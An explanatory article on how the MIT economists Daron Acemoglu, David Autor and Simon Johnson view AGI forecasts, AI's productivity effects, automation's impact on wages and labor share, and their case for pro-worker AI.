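# Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson on AGI hype, existential risk and near-term AI harms

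## The three economists and the dispute over AI's dangers

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who study how new technology changes work and who profits from the change. All three think artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious damage. They talk most about damage to jobs, wages and democracy, which they trace to decisions that companies and governments are making now. Many AI researchers, and some heads of AI companies, also fear that machines far more capable than people will escape human control. Both groups speak of AI's "dangers", but they are mostly addressing different questions rather than disagreeing about the same one.

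### Who they are

Acemoglu became known for his research on institutions, the laws and political arrangements that determine who holds power and who can get rich. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he and James A. Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that nations prosper because of their political institutions. Acemoglu, Robinson and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for related work.

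Johnson's interest in institutions grew out of his work in Poland. According to the IMF's *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (2025), he worked with the country's first noncommunist government as a young researcher and studied how private firms emerged there after the Iron Curtain fell. The Hamilton Project's *Simon Johnson* lists his chair at MIT's business school and his time as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007–08. He and Acemoglu wrote *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and prosperity. He has also worked for the British government, first as an AI ambassador and, since June 2026, as chair of its AI Economics Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a research body that measures AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth and leaves policy to ministers. The institute has agreed to collaborate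 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, so Johnson will be working with companies in a sector he criticizes.

Autor is a labor economist best known for his research on the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to cheap Chinese imports, especially after 2000. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, quoted in MIT News' *3 Questions*, calls him probably "the most insightful and influential scholar of the labor market" in decades. Autor has no Nobel, and he told the comedian Jon Stewart in April 2026 that not having one is the greater distinction at MIT (interview with Autor and Acemoglu, transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

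The three launched the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative on January 22, 2024. AI was only part of its subject. Autor told MIT News that the past 40 years had been hard on the 65 percent of American workers without a four-year degree, and he blamed globalization, the decline of unions and policy changes along with automation. In July 2025 the initiative became part of the larger Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, which gives more attention to wealth inequality and the technology sector's part in it. A gift from James and Cathleen Stone's foundation made the center possible. MIT's announcement named Acemoglu as head and the other two as co-directors, but the center lists all three as co-directors and dates its official launch to November 3, 2025.

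In February 2026 the three economists also released a joint essay on "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skill more valuable. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) describes the online discussion that accompanied it. But Acemoglu has written far more about AI's dangers than Autor or Johnson, and his opinions are not a joint position.

### Four questions that run together

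Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Thompson (2025), in *How Superintelligent AI Could Upend Work and Politics*, gives a common one, a system that can do nearly all valuable cognitive work at least as well as people can. Acemoglu sets the bar much higher. He told Stewart that AGI, taken seriously, means models that do everything better than the very best experts, and that could take over physical work too once engineers combine them with flexible robots. That is close to what other writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually everything. Acemoglu's view that AGI is not coming "anytime soon" therefore does not rule out a system that matches a competent accountant, lawyer and programmer at nearly all their desk work, which could count as AGI under Thompson's definition.

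Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Near-term harms are damage from AI that exists now or will soon, such as inequality, concentrated power, misinformation and surveillance. A system can be perfectly aligned and still cause near-term harm. For example, software that monitors warehouse workers exactly as their employer wishes is aligned with the employer, but it still puts the workers under surveillance. Acemoglu's complaint about the word "alignment" starts from this problem. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) quotes him asking, "Which humans? Whose objectives?"

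With the terms in hand, the dispute comes apart into four questions:

- How capable will AI become?
- How fast will it change the economy?
- Could people lose control of it?
- Who gains from it?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. For example, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a survey in which academic economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but, on average, did not expect dramatically different economic outcomes to follow. Electric power is a precedent, since factory owners had to redesign their floors to get the most out of it, and that took more than forty years.

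Slow adoption does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though, because a company could lose control of a model inside its own laboratory before any customer had used it. And even if AI is powerful, stays under human control and is adopted quickly, it might still enrich only the people who own it.

The Stewart interview shows how easily the questions merge. Stewart opens the program by setting aside Iran and climate change to worry about "a third existential threat", AI. Neither guest adopts the phrase, and the conversation that follows is about white-collar jobs, surveillance, and who owns the data and the companies. Acemoglu says "Armageddon" at one point, but he means a labor market in which every occupation sheds workers at once, so that people who lose one job have no other to go to. He adds that he does not expect this soon.

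Acemoglu also complained that the press had spent about ten years believing the "tech barons" could do no wrong and had now moved on to killer robots and doom. He called the change a useful corrective but said it still missed the most important conversation, about what people should use AI for. Four months later he made a similar point to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, saying that AI is dangerous and that giving in to fear is the worst response to it.

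### Technology as a choice

Despite their differences, the three all believe that people choose the direction a technology takes. Autor put this most bluntly when the initiative began. He said the prevailing view among economists treated technological change as a force of nature to which workers must adapt or be left behind, and that "this assumption is false." Acemoglu and Johnson draw the same conclusion from history in *Power and Progress*, writing that there is "nothing automatic about new technologies bringing widespread prosperity" (quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*).

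The choice they care about most is between automation and new tasks. Automation means using machines for tasks that people did before. New tasks are work for people that did not exist until a technology made it possible or valuable. A school with money for one AI system could adopt AI in either way. It could buy a program that gives the lessons and marks the homework, and then employ fewer teachers. Or it could buy a tool, perhaps built on the same underlying model, that shows each teacher which pupils are struggling with fractions and where their reasoning goes wrong. The teacher then has a new task, giving individual help that was hardly possible when she had thirty exercise books to check and no time.

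Autor's favorite real example of new work is the data scientist. He told Stewart that the United States has about 250,000 of them, earning a median of around $120,000 a year, and that the occupation did not exist twenty years ago. Johnson's example of a technology that creates little new work is Waymo's driverless taxi. In an interview with Curran (2026), *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist*, he said that Uber and Lyft hurt taxi drivers but created many new driving jobs, whereas Waymo mainly replaces people with machines. The new human work he could find there was closing a door that a passenger had left stuck, for which a gig worker gets about $20.

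In *Simon Johnson*, a September 2025 interview, Johnson told Becker that the current enthusiasm for self-driving vehicles goes back to a US Defense Department contest about twenty years ago, which offered $1 million in prize money and drew a lot of talent into the field. If that is right, a government can redirect invention quite cheaply, though this contest directed it toward replacing drivers.

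Autor pointed out that manufacturers who bought numerically controlled machine tools expected to replace skilled workers or make their skills unnecessary, but ended up turning them into programmers. He also said that it is easy to predict which work a technology will automate and hard to predict what new work will appear, or who will do it. This complicates efforts to steer AI, because a government can reward tools that help teachers but can't identify the occupations of 2045 and aim for them.

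### Where the three part ways

Tawil's paper sorts prominent voices on AI and jobs into three camps. "The alarmed", such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. "The patient" expect change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and organizations are slow. "The excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it destroys. Tawil puts Acemoglu among the patient and Autor, with a qualification, among the excited, but does not include Johnson.

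The asterisk separates Autor from his neighbors in that camp, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan. Tawil calls those two market optimists, who think market forces will produce good outcomes even if policy stays as it is. Tawil classes Autor as a conditional optimist, someone who finds large-scale job creation plausible but thinks it depends on institutions, including whether society rewards the kinds of AI that create jobs. Autor has written that AI could help restore middle-class work "if used well", and that this is "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

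Acemoglu, too, fits only partly into the patient camp. He agrees with it on timing. Tawil quotes him writing that "neither the economic theory nor the data support" exuberant forecasts of productivity, and his own estimate of the gains is modest. But Tawil also describes the patient as favoring a "wait and see" approach with limited government intervention, which Acemoglu opposes. He told Stewart that uncertainty about the timetable "is a very bad reason to be complacent". He is uncertain about it himself, placing himself between the people who call AI a bubble and those who expect upheaval within five years. He said he could not in good conscience give either outcome a probability of zero.

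On the same program, Acemoglu described how he and Autor disagree. Both believe AI could make workers more expert. Acemoglu thinks the industry, now intent on automation, would have to change its focus completely for this to happen, and he suggested that Autor expects better things to emerge somehow, whatever the companies do. "I'm not sure I agree with that," Autor said, and much of what he said afterward supports his objection. He saw no guarantee that technology firms, or even the market, were heading toward pro-worker AI, and he called AI "God's gift to authoritarians" because it is so good for monitoring and central control.

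Autor and Acemoglu still disagree partly about motives. Autor thinks most technology leaders mean no harm but do not know how to build pro-worker AI, and he guessed that Amodei would be very interested if someone showed him how. Acemoglu answered that these leaders are not interested, because the industry has locked itself into an AGI "craze" in which people gain status by how close they can get to AGI. Neither man offered evidence about what any executive wants, but Acemoglu's explanation depends less on private motives, since a race for status can push even well-meaning people toward AGI.

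They also differ on what AGI would do to work if it arrived. Economists since David Ricardo have held that someone who is worse at everything can still find a useful job. Even if one person is better at both winemaking and podcasting, that person's hours are limited, so it makes sense to leave one to somebody else. Acemoglu argues that AGI would break this reasoning, because the models would run very cheaply and have the advantage in all human work. Autor doubts that even AGI would put everyone out of work. He says many problems are about who has control, ownership rights or information, and better computation does not solve them. MIT would not be reorganized tomorrow, he says, just because he produced an AGI's plan for it today. Acemoglu replied that this depends on whether the person holding the plan also has dictatorial powers, and Autor granted that without democracy "we're in more trouble".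 Autor's example shows that someone would still have to negotiate and decide, but not how many people could earn a living that way.

Johnson is harder to place because he says so little about AGI. Neither the interview with Becker nor the one with Curran, in April 2026, mentions AGI or human extinction. He plainly focuses on other issues, though this does not prove that he dismisses the risk. He told Curran that AI's current path leads to a net loss of "good jobs, jobs with dignity", with many people pushed down out of the middle, though he does not expect mass unemployment. He still called the replacement of people in routine jobs the likely "default" in a July 2026 interview with Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*.

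Johnson seems to expect AI to take effect sooner than Acemoglu does. He told Curran that electricity needed 35 years to have its full effect because companies had to build new factories, but that AI will not take that long because it spreads over digital networks that already exist. Autor distinguishes between occupations. Replacing every truck in the country would take decades, which would give drivers time to retire and young people time to choose other work, while call-center jobs, which are about as numerous, could disappear very quickly.

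Yet Johnson shares Acemoglu's doubts about a productivity boom, finding the talk of one "a bit exaggerated." He suspects that firms often adopt AI to control the workflow and their workers. His larger worry is political. He told Becker that relatively few people control AI's direction and that hardly anyone is willing to stand up to them.

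## Why they doubt that AGI will soon transform the economy

In April 2024, in the first draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by at most 0.71 percent over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In a hostile review on Marginal Revolution, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that this was the total for the decade, or about 0.07 percent a year.

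### How he got the number

The calculation multiplies two quantities:

TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that works best for small changes. If haircuts make up 1 percent of the economy and a new clipper makes them 10 percent cheaper to produce, the whole economy becomes only about 0.1 percent more productive, because haircuts are such a small share of spending.

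Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about a quarter of that work within ten years, which left 4.6 percent. He averaged the results of early experiments and found that AI tools cut labor costs by about 27 percent. Labor accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives this figure as the upper limit, replacing the draft's 0.71 percent.

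Acemoglu then cut the estimate further, because the experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Harder tasks, such as deciding which department's budget to cut, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure to learn from. If a quarter of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain falls from 0.66 to about 0.54 percent. Acemoglu's own adjustment produced a ceiling of 0.55 percent in the draft and 0.53 percent in the published paper.

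In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, still gave the draft's figure of 0.55 percent as Acemoglu's estimate of the rise in TFP, along with a rise of 1 to 1.5 percent in GDP. GDP rises more than TFP because companies also invest in equipment to use the new technology, and that investment adds to output.

If AI affected tasks worth 40 percent of GDP and cut their cost by 30 percent, the gain would be 12 percent over the decade, about eighteen times as large. But 40 percent is hard to reach, as Acemoglu explained in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which appears in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He had predicted that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20 percent of American work. To reach 40 percent,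 AI would also have to do work that requires judgment, social skill or physical labor, and nearly every employer who could use it would have to do so. This is why he told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI".

The arithmetic supports him only if AGI means something fairly modest. Acemoglu defined AGI to Stewart as models that beat the best experts at everything. A 30 percent saving does not require such models, since competent AI would be enough if it worked in enough places, and it leaves a lot of work for people.

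Better models would also raise the estimate, but by less than wider adoption would. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted consulting, data analysis and management tasks, put newer evidence into the same formula and got a gain of 19.9 percent over ten years. The study counted every task that AI could affect, without allowing for slow adoption, and used a projected productivity gain of 175.1 percent where Acemoglu had used 27. Using that figure overstates the cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour costs about 64 percent less per unit of output. Correcting for this lowers the gain to about 7 percent, and restoring Acemoglu's limit on adoption lowers it to 1.7 percent.

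| Assumptions | Affected share of GDP | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's published estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Newer models, his limit on adoption | 4.6% | 36% | 1.7% |
| Newer models, all exposed tasks | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| Hypothetical wide automation | 40% | 30% | 12% |

### Why he expects adoption to be slow

A model can be very good at most parts of a job and still be unable to replace the person who does it. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes all twenty without a mistake about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 36 percent. The odds are better in real jobs, because people and models can catch errors along the way. But someone has to catch them, and Acemoglu notes that engineers often spend a lot of time debugging code that AI has written. The MIT Stone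 Center quotes him calling it "a losing proposition" to market AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as replacements for people.

He knows the problem from his own use of speech recognition. In 1997 he developed a repetitive strain injury in both arms and began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first program that could follow ordinary continuous speech. It was nearly 95 percent accurate even on the slow computers of the time, and he expected it to improve quickly. But a Belgian company bought Dragon in 2000 and went bankrupt within months, and the next owner gradually shifted its focus from consumers to hospitals and businesses. Acemoglu says in the essay that speech recognition on a PC is now only slightly better than it was in 2000.

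A recent version of the dictation software Dragon is claimed to be 99 percent accurate under ideal conditions. At that rate, a 200-word email would still have about two wrong words, and one of them may reverse the meaning, so the user has to reread everything. The remaining difficulties come from words that sound alike and from unusual expressions. Acemoglu calls these "last-mile" problems, and full automation would have to solve all of them.

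The last-mile lesson applies to today's AI better than Dragon's business history does. Dragon's technology was tied to one owner after another, whereas several rich companies now sell similar AI models and a dissatisfied customer can switch. Speech recognition on phones also got much better during those years without Dragon's help.

Early results from companies only loosely support Acemoglu's view on reliability. He writes in the essay that radiologists and other clinicians have had trouble combining their own expertise with AI tools, and that several studies and reports found no significant productivity gain at most firms that adopted AI. The cause could be unreliable models, or companies may not yet have learned to use AI well. He also allows that newer kinds of AI may do much better, so an employer planning several years ahead should not count on the problem lasting.

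Acemoglu's other reason is that organizations change slowly. New York and London had central power stations by 1881, but in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. A company that adopts AI has to decide what it wants the models to do, reassign tasks between models and workers, and teach its professionals to work with the models. He also points out that forecasts that radiologists, drivers and accountants would disappear have not come true, and that hospitals need more radiologists than before.

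Johnson told Curran that he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did because the networks already exist. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out a mechanism suggested on Marginal Revolution: much of the benefit may come from the least productive firms going out of business. Slow firms would not have to reorganize for the economy to benefit, because new firms that have used AI from the start could take their customers.

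In July 2026, Acemoglu discussed his estimate again with Cowen in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He said models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that companies need in order to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He thought it would be "a game-changer" if agents could help build those applications so that small and medium-sized firms could buy them off the shelf within two or three years. But he expected progress to remain somewhat slow, and said he would revise his estimate up "a little bit, but not radically".

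Cowen suggested that AI could add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. That would come to about 5 percent over a decade, far above any of Acemoglu's estimates. Acemoglu replied that the 1990s boom followed some twenty years of investment and that growth over the whole period was not especially rapid. He expects the same pattern between 2024 and 2034, with one or two very good years.

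### Autor on the pace of change

Autor also thinks change has come more slowly than many people forecast. MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn’t coming anytime soon* (2026) quotes him telling The Guardian that "the world is not changing as fast as they predicted". His remark is about the forecasts so far, and doesn't commit him to Acemoglu's 0.55 percent figure or to the same pace of change for truck drivers and call-center workers.

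All three economists have also signed a much more dramatic statement, which calls for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists them among the signatories as the center's co-directors. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years (Fortune, 2026) and that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

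The organizers released the statement on July 13, two days before Acemoglu told Cowen that he would raise his estimate only a little. The two positions are compatible, because the statement describes what "may" and "could" happen, while the estimate is what he expects. The 0.55 percent estimate is therefore not proof that Acemoglu sees nothing to prepare for.

### Faster progress in the models

Acemoglu says his expectations about AI models have held up worse than his expectations about their use. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen pressed him, pointing out that Anthropic had become a trillion-dollar company, its revenue was climbing steeply and models seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace. Only the last point is about capability. The revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, and the valuation shows that investors expect them to pay much more, but neither shows how much more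 customers produce with it.

In June, Lichtenberg had reported Acemoglu's view that current models can't sense the mood of a group or make non-obvious connections across domains. Better models may overcome these weaknesses. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is more likely to hold as models improve, because it depends on whether a task has an objective measure of success, not on how hard people find it. He thinks many tasks lack such a measure, but coding has one because a computer can run a program and test whether it works. A model that writes excellent code might still be bad at deciding which supplier a firm should keep.

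*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects that the gains will keep growing as developers scale up their models. But its 175.1 percent figure is extrapolated from that trend, and nobody has measured a gain that large across the economy.

The heads of AI companies forecast much more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his billionaire rivals reportedly expect it even sooner. If they mean AI that beats top experts at everything, they are predicting AGI by Acemoglu's demanding definition. They know their models better than outsiders do, but they also gain when investors believe them.

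These forecasts concern capability, not economic effect. In his October 2026 exchange with Gans, Acemoglu said current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", though he doubts that they are on a path to superintelligence. The most important question for his economic estimate is whether AI can speed up research, including research on AI itself, because the formula leaves out this effect.

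### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's formula covers cheaper ways of doing existing work but leaves out new products and new tasks. Cowen thinks this omission alone makes the exercise misleading. Acemoglu wrote in the draft that he left out new tasks because they are hard to measure, the industry is concentrating on automation and advertising instead, and the best outcomes may require new institutions. Cowen replied that Acemoglu could not bring himself to say that the gains from new tasks would be small, "Because they won't be." Acemoglu also worried that some new tasks would do harm, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, but Marginal Revolution found no empirical argument in the draft that most new AI products would be harmful in this way.

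Acemoglu's larger omission is the gains from better science, which he set aside because they might not arrive within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses the possibility of such gains in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing power to make discoveries, could double productivity growth.

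Suppose TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a decade. At 2 percent a year, it would grow by about 22 percent over the decade. The difference is far larger than any adjustment Acemoglu could make to the cost of existing tasks. If AI also speeds up AI research, the inputs to his formula are no longer constant, because each new generation of models can do more tasks at lower cost.

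Faster research does not guarantee faster growth, however. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work by the economist Charles Jones on bottlenecks, the steps in research that are hard to improve and so limit everything else. For example, if a drug company spends half its time designing a drug and half testing it on patients, AI that designs the drug instantly only doubles the company's speed. Bottlenecks should limit AI research less than medicine because AI experiments run on computers, but computing power is expensive and each experiment still takes time.

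The omission is a good reason to doubt that 0.55 percent is a limit on what AI could do by 2034, but it isn't evidence of how much faster research will go.

### The dispute with The Economist

The estimate drew public criticism in August 2026, when The Economist attacked Acemoglu's work under the headline "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Mindel's *Extraordinary Machine* (2026), the magazine criticized his research on both institutions and AI. It questioned his 2024 productivity forecast, which the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had also criticized, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. Acemoglu conceded that he had missed "agentic AI". Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), which sides with Acemoglu, reports that the magazine found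 his arguments about AI too pessimistic to be credible.

Acemoglu first replied on X that the article in *The Economist* felt "like a hit piece". The magazine then published a letter from him. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that he called the article hostile, weak and in bad faith, and objected to its anonymous sources. The magazine had written that some economists say what they really think of him once someone buys them a drink. He asked whether it would print a letter from him saying that, after a few drinks, most people tell him a subscription is no longer worth the money. Yıldız's *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (2026) quotes him as adding that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, then it was the criticism that was unconvincing.

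His complaint about anonymous sources is fair, but it doesn't make the forecast more convincing. The concession about agents matters more, because agents could change both factors behind his 4.6 percent estimate. They can take on longer pieces of work, which raises the share of tasks that AI can affect, and they might make AI easier for companies to adopt.

### Jobs so far

Evidence on jobs fits Acemoglu's view much better. HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. The lost jobs and stalled hiring are signs of weakness, but mass replacement of workers would look very different. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000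 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies choose to say, and it leaves out people they never hired because of AI.

An average across the whole labor market can easily hide a change in one group's employment, and young people looking for their first jobs are the most likely to be missed. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap that its researchers link to AI had widened to 19 percent for young workers.

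Company surveys also point to slow replacement. The economics newsletter Noahpinion reports that among firms using AI, 44 percent said it supplemented or improved work employees already did, 11 percent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing, and only 10 percent said it performed a task an employee used to do. The newsletter also cites research by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), who found that companies adopting more AI tend to hire people, including for entry-level jobs. These findings fit Acemoglu's forecast that AI will replace little human work in the near term, but fit less well with his decision to leave new tasks out of the estimate because the industry was paying little attention to them.

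Acemoglu's formula predicts productivity, which layoffs and unemployment don't measure. If a company produces much more with the same staff, total factor productivity rises even though nobody loses a job. Today's job figures are also weak evidence about the effects of models that companies have only just begun to use. They are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but Acemoglu's estimate for 2034 could still prove far too low.

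## The harms they put first and their case against automation as the goal

A company can become more productive without paying anyone more. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call the belief that technological progress, including automation, raises wages and spreads prosperity the "productivity bandwagon". They say the historical record contradicts this belief, and much of their case against making automation the goal of AI rests on how progress can fail to have these effects.

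### How automation can lower wages

Acemoglu treats production as a set of tasks, and automation as moving some of them from labor to capital (machines and software). *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu 2023) describes two opposing effects on wages. Workers who lose their tasks have to compete for other work, which lowers wages. But the company's costs also fall, so it can lower its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines can't do, which raises wages.

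The upward push can be tiny. Suppose a warehouse pays a sorter $20 an hour and a machine can do the same work for $19. If the warehouse buys the machine, the sorter loses her job, and the saving of a dollar an hour won't create much demand for workers elsewhere. If the machine cost $2 an hour, she would still lose her job, but the $18 saving could go into lower prices or new business, and some of it would end up as other people's wages. Acemoglu and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo call something like the $19 machine a "so-so technology" because it is good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer.

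The $19 machine can even make the economy poorer. If a minimum wage keeps the sorter's pay at $20 and she can't find another job, the warehouse saves a dollar an hour by using the machine. But the economy now uses up $19 worth of machinery an hour on work she was available to do, and no more parcels get sorted. Acemoglu calls this "excessive automation". In his model, an unemployed person's time is worth nothing, which exaggerates the loss. But the model's basic version also leaves out the effects of unemployment on families and towns.

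Automation also reduces labor's share of income, even when it raises wages. If output grows by 20 percent while labor's share falls from 60 to 55 percent, workers as a group earn 10 percent more and capital owners earn 35 percent more. Since a small part of the population owns most of the capital, inequality rises. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. In the whole economy it fell from 58 to 52 percent.

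Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the variation in US wage changes between 1980 and 2016. Weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and trade with China also contributed. AI had little effect because American employers only began using it more after 2016. The estimate is therefore about robots and office software, and applying it to AI assumes that companies will use AI in a similar way.

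The three economists think new tasks are the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labor's share of income to zero. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, but railways, new factories and offices eventually created better-paid work. In the United States, labor's share rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century. Autor and colleagues found that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

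Autor's research also shows why this is little comfort to someone who has just lost a job. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared across much the same range of occupations as existing work. Factories needed people to run numerically controlled machines, and offices needed stenographers and Dictaphone operators. After 1980, automation mostly removed production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. Laid-off machinists could not easily become data scientists, though their children might.

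### Why they think the industry automates too much

In their joint paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that automation is not immoral and often makes things cheaper and easier. None of them wants to stop it. They object to an automation-first strategy, whose main aim is to replace human work, and they believe AI companies are following one. They concede that their evidence for this is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. In some surveys, far more companies use AI to supplement employees than to replace them. This seems to count against their belief, but the surveys describe what customers do with AI, not what developers are aiming for.

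Acemoglu's July 2026 essay gives four reasons why the industry pursues automation, according to the summary that 虎嗅网 published with its Chinese translation. The original appeared in a new quarterly funded by Microsoft AI, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). Microsoft has a large stake in the argument.

One reason is that big technology companies already make their money from software and advertising. In their joint paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that these companies know how to sell automation software to businesses, whereas a tool that helps nurses take on new work might need years of investment first.

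Another is that a few companies dominate the market and make it hard for newcomers to compete. A start-up that hopes to sell its product, or itself, to one of them has to build what that company wants.

Acemoglu also blames belief in AGI. Acemoglu (2026), in *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, calls the pursuit of AGI obsessive. He defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at most of the economically most valuable tasks, which is a lower bar than the one he gave Stewart. By either definition, a laboratory that builds AGI has built something that can do people's jobs. A company that expects AGI in three years has little reason to spend that time developing a tool for electricians.

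The last reason is that technology leaders tend to undervalue human skill. Acemoglu argues in the essay that people learn from a few examples, from watching others and from trying things out, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He compares people and AI to Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who succeeded at Apple because neither tried to replace the other. The contrast in how they learn may not last, because developers already train models through a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning, which rewards behavior that scores well.

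Buyers of AI, like the companies that make it, may have a motive to automate too much. Suppose a firm has a hit product that only its experienced staff know how to make. Those workers can demand high pay, so managers gain by making them replaceable, even if the new process is slightly less efficient. The joint paper cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo finding that firms target such well-paid tasks. It adds that the US taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them.

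A manager might accept all of this and still have to automate, because a competitor that cuts its costs first can take the firm's customers. The pressure is weak when a machine saves only a dollar an hour. But when workers earn much more than they could elsewhere, the firm can save a lot even if the economy gains almost nothing. In that case, appeals to individual managers are unlikely to work, and a tax change that applies to every firm at once has a better chance. In their joint paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also admit that tools for workers may simply be less profitable than automation. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, but they have no data to rule it out.

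### Pro-worker AI

In their joint paper, the three economists call a technology pro-worker only if it makes human skill more valuable "by expanding worker capabilities." They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet, so it creates skilled jobs without taking them from others.

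Their general scheme has five categories:

| Kind of technology | Example | Labor's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at current tasks | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Little change | Depends |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Little change | Depends |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
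| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Could rise or fall | Depends |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber optics, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

The best evidence among their real examples comes from China, where food couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building. Deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers therefore completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that converts between text and speech during the call. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, went on to outperform the others.

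The evidence from the other cases is weaker. Engineers at Schneider Electric reportedly used an AI assistant to halve the time they spent on maintenance reports, but the paper has no data on their wages. Almost 80 percent of US patent examiners had used AI search by June 2024, but the economists call it only tentatively pro-worker because it might just speed up existing work. They are also helping to develop a teaching tool of the kind they recommend, and they plan to evaluate it first in India.

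Their examples also show how hard it is to pick the right tools in advance. An app called Empowerment Companion guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results by camera. Amazon's Flex app directs and monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. The economists guess that the two apps use much the same technology and differ in intention. They ask whether employers might eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex, and whether Amazon could do as well with a gentler app. They answer, "We cannot, at present, answer either question with confidence."

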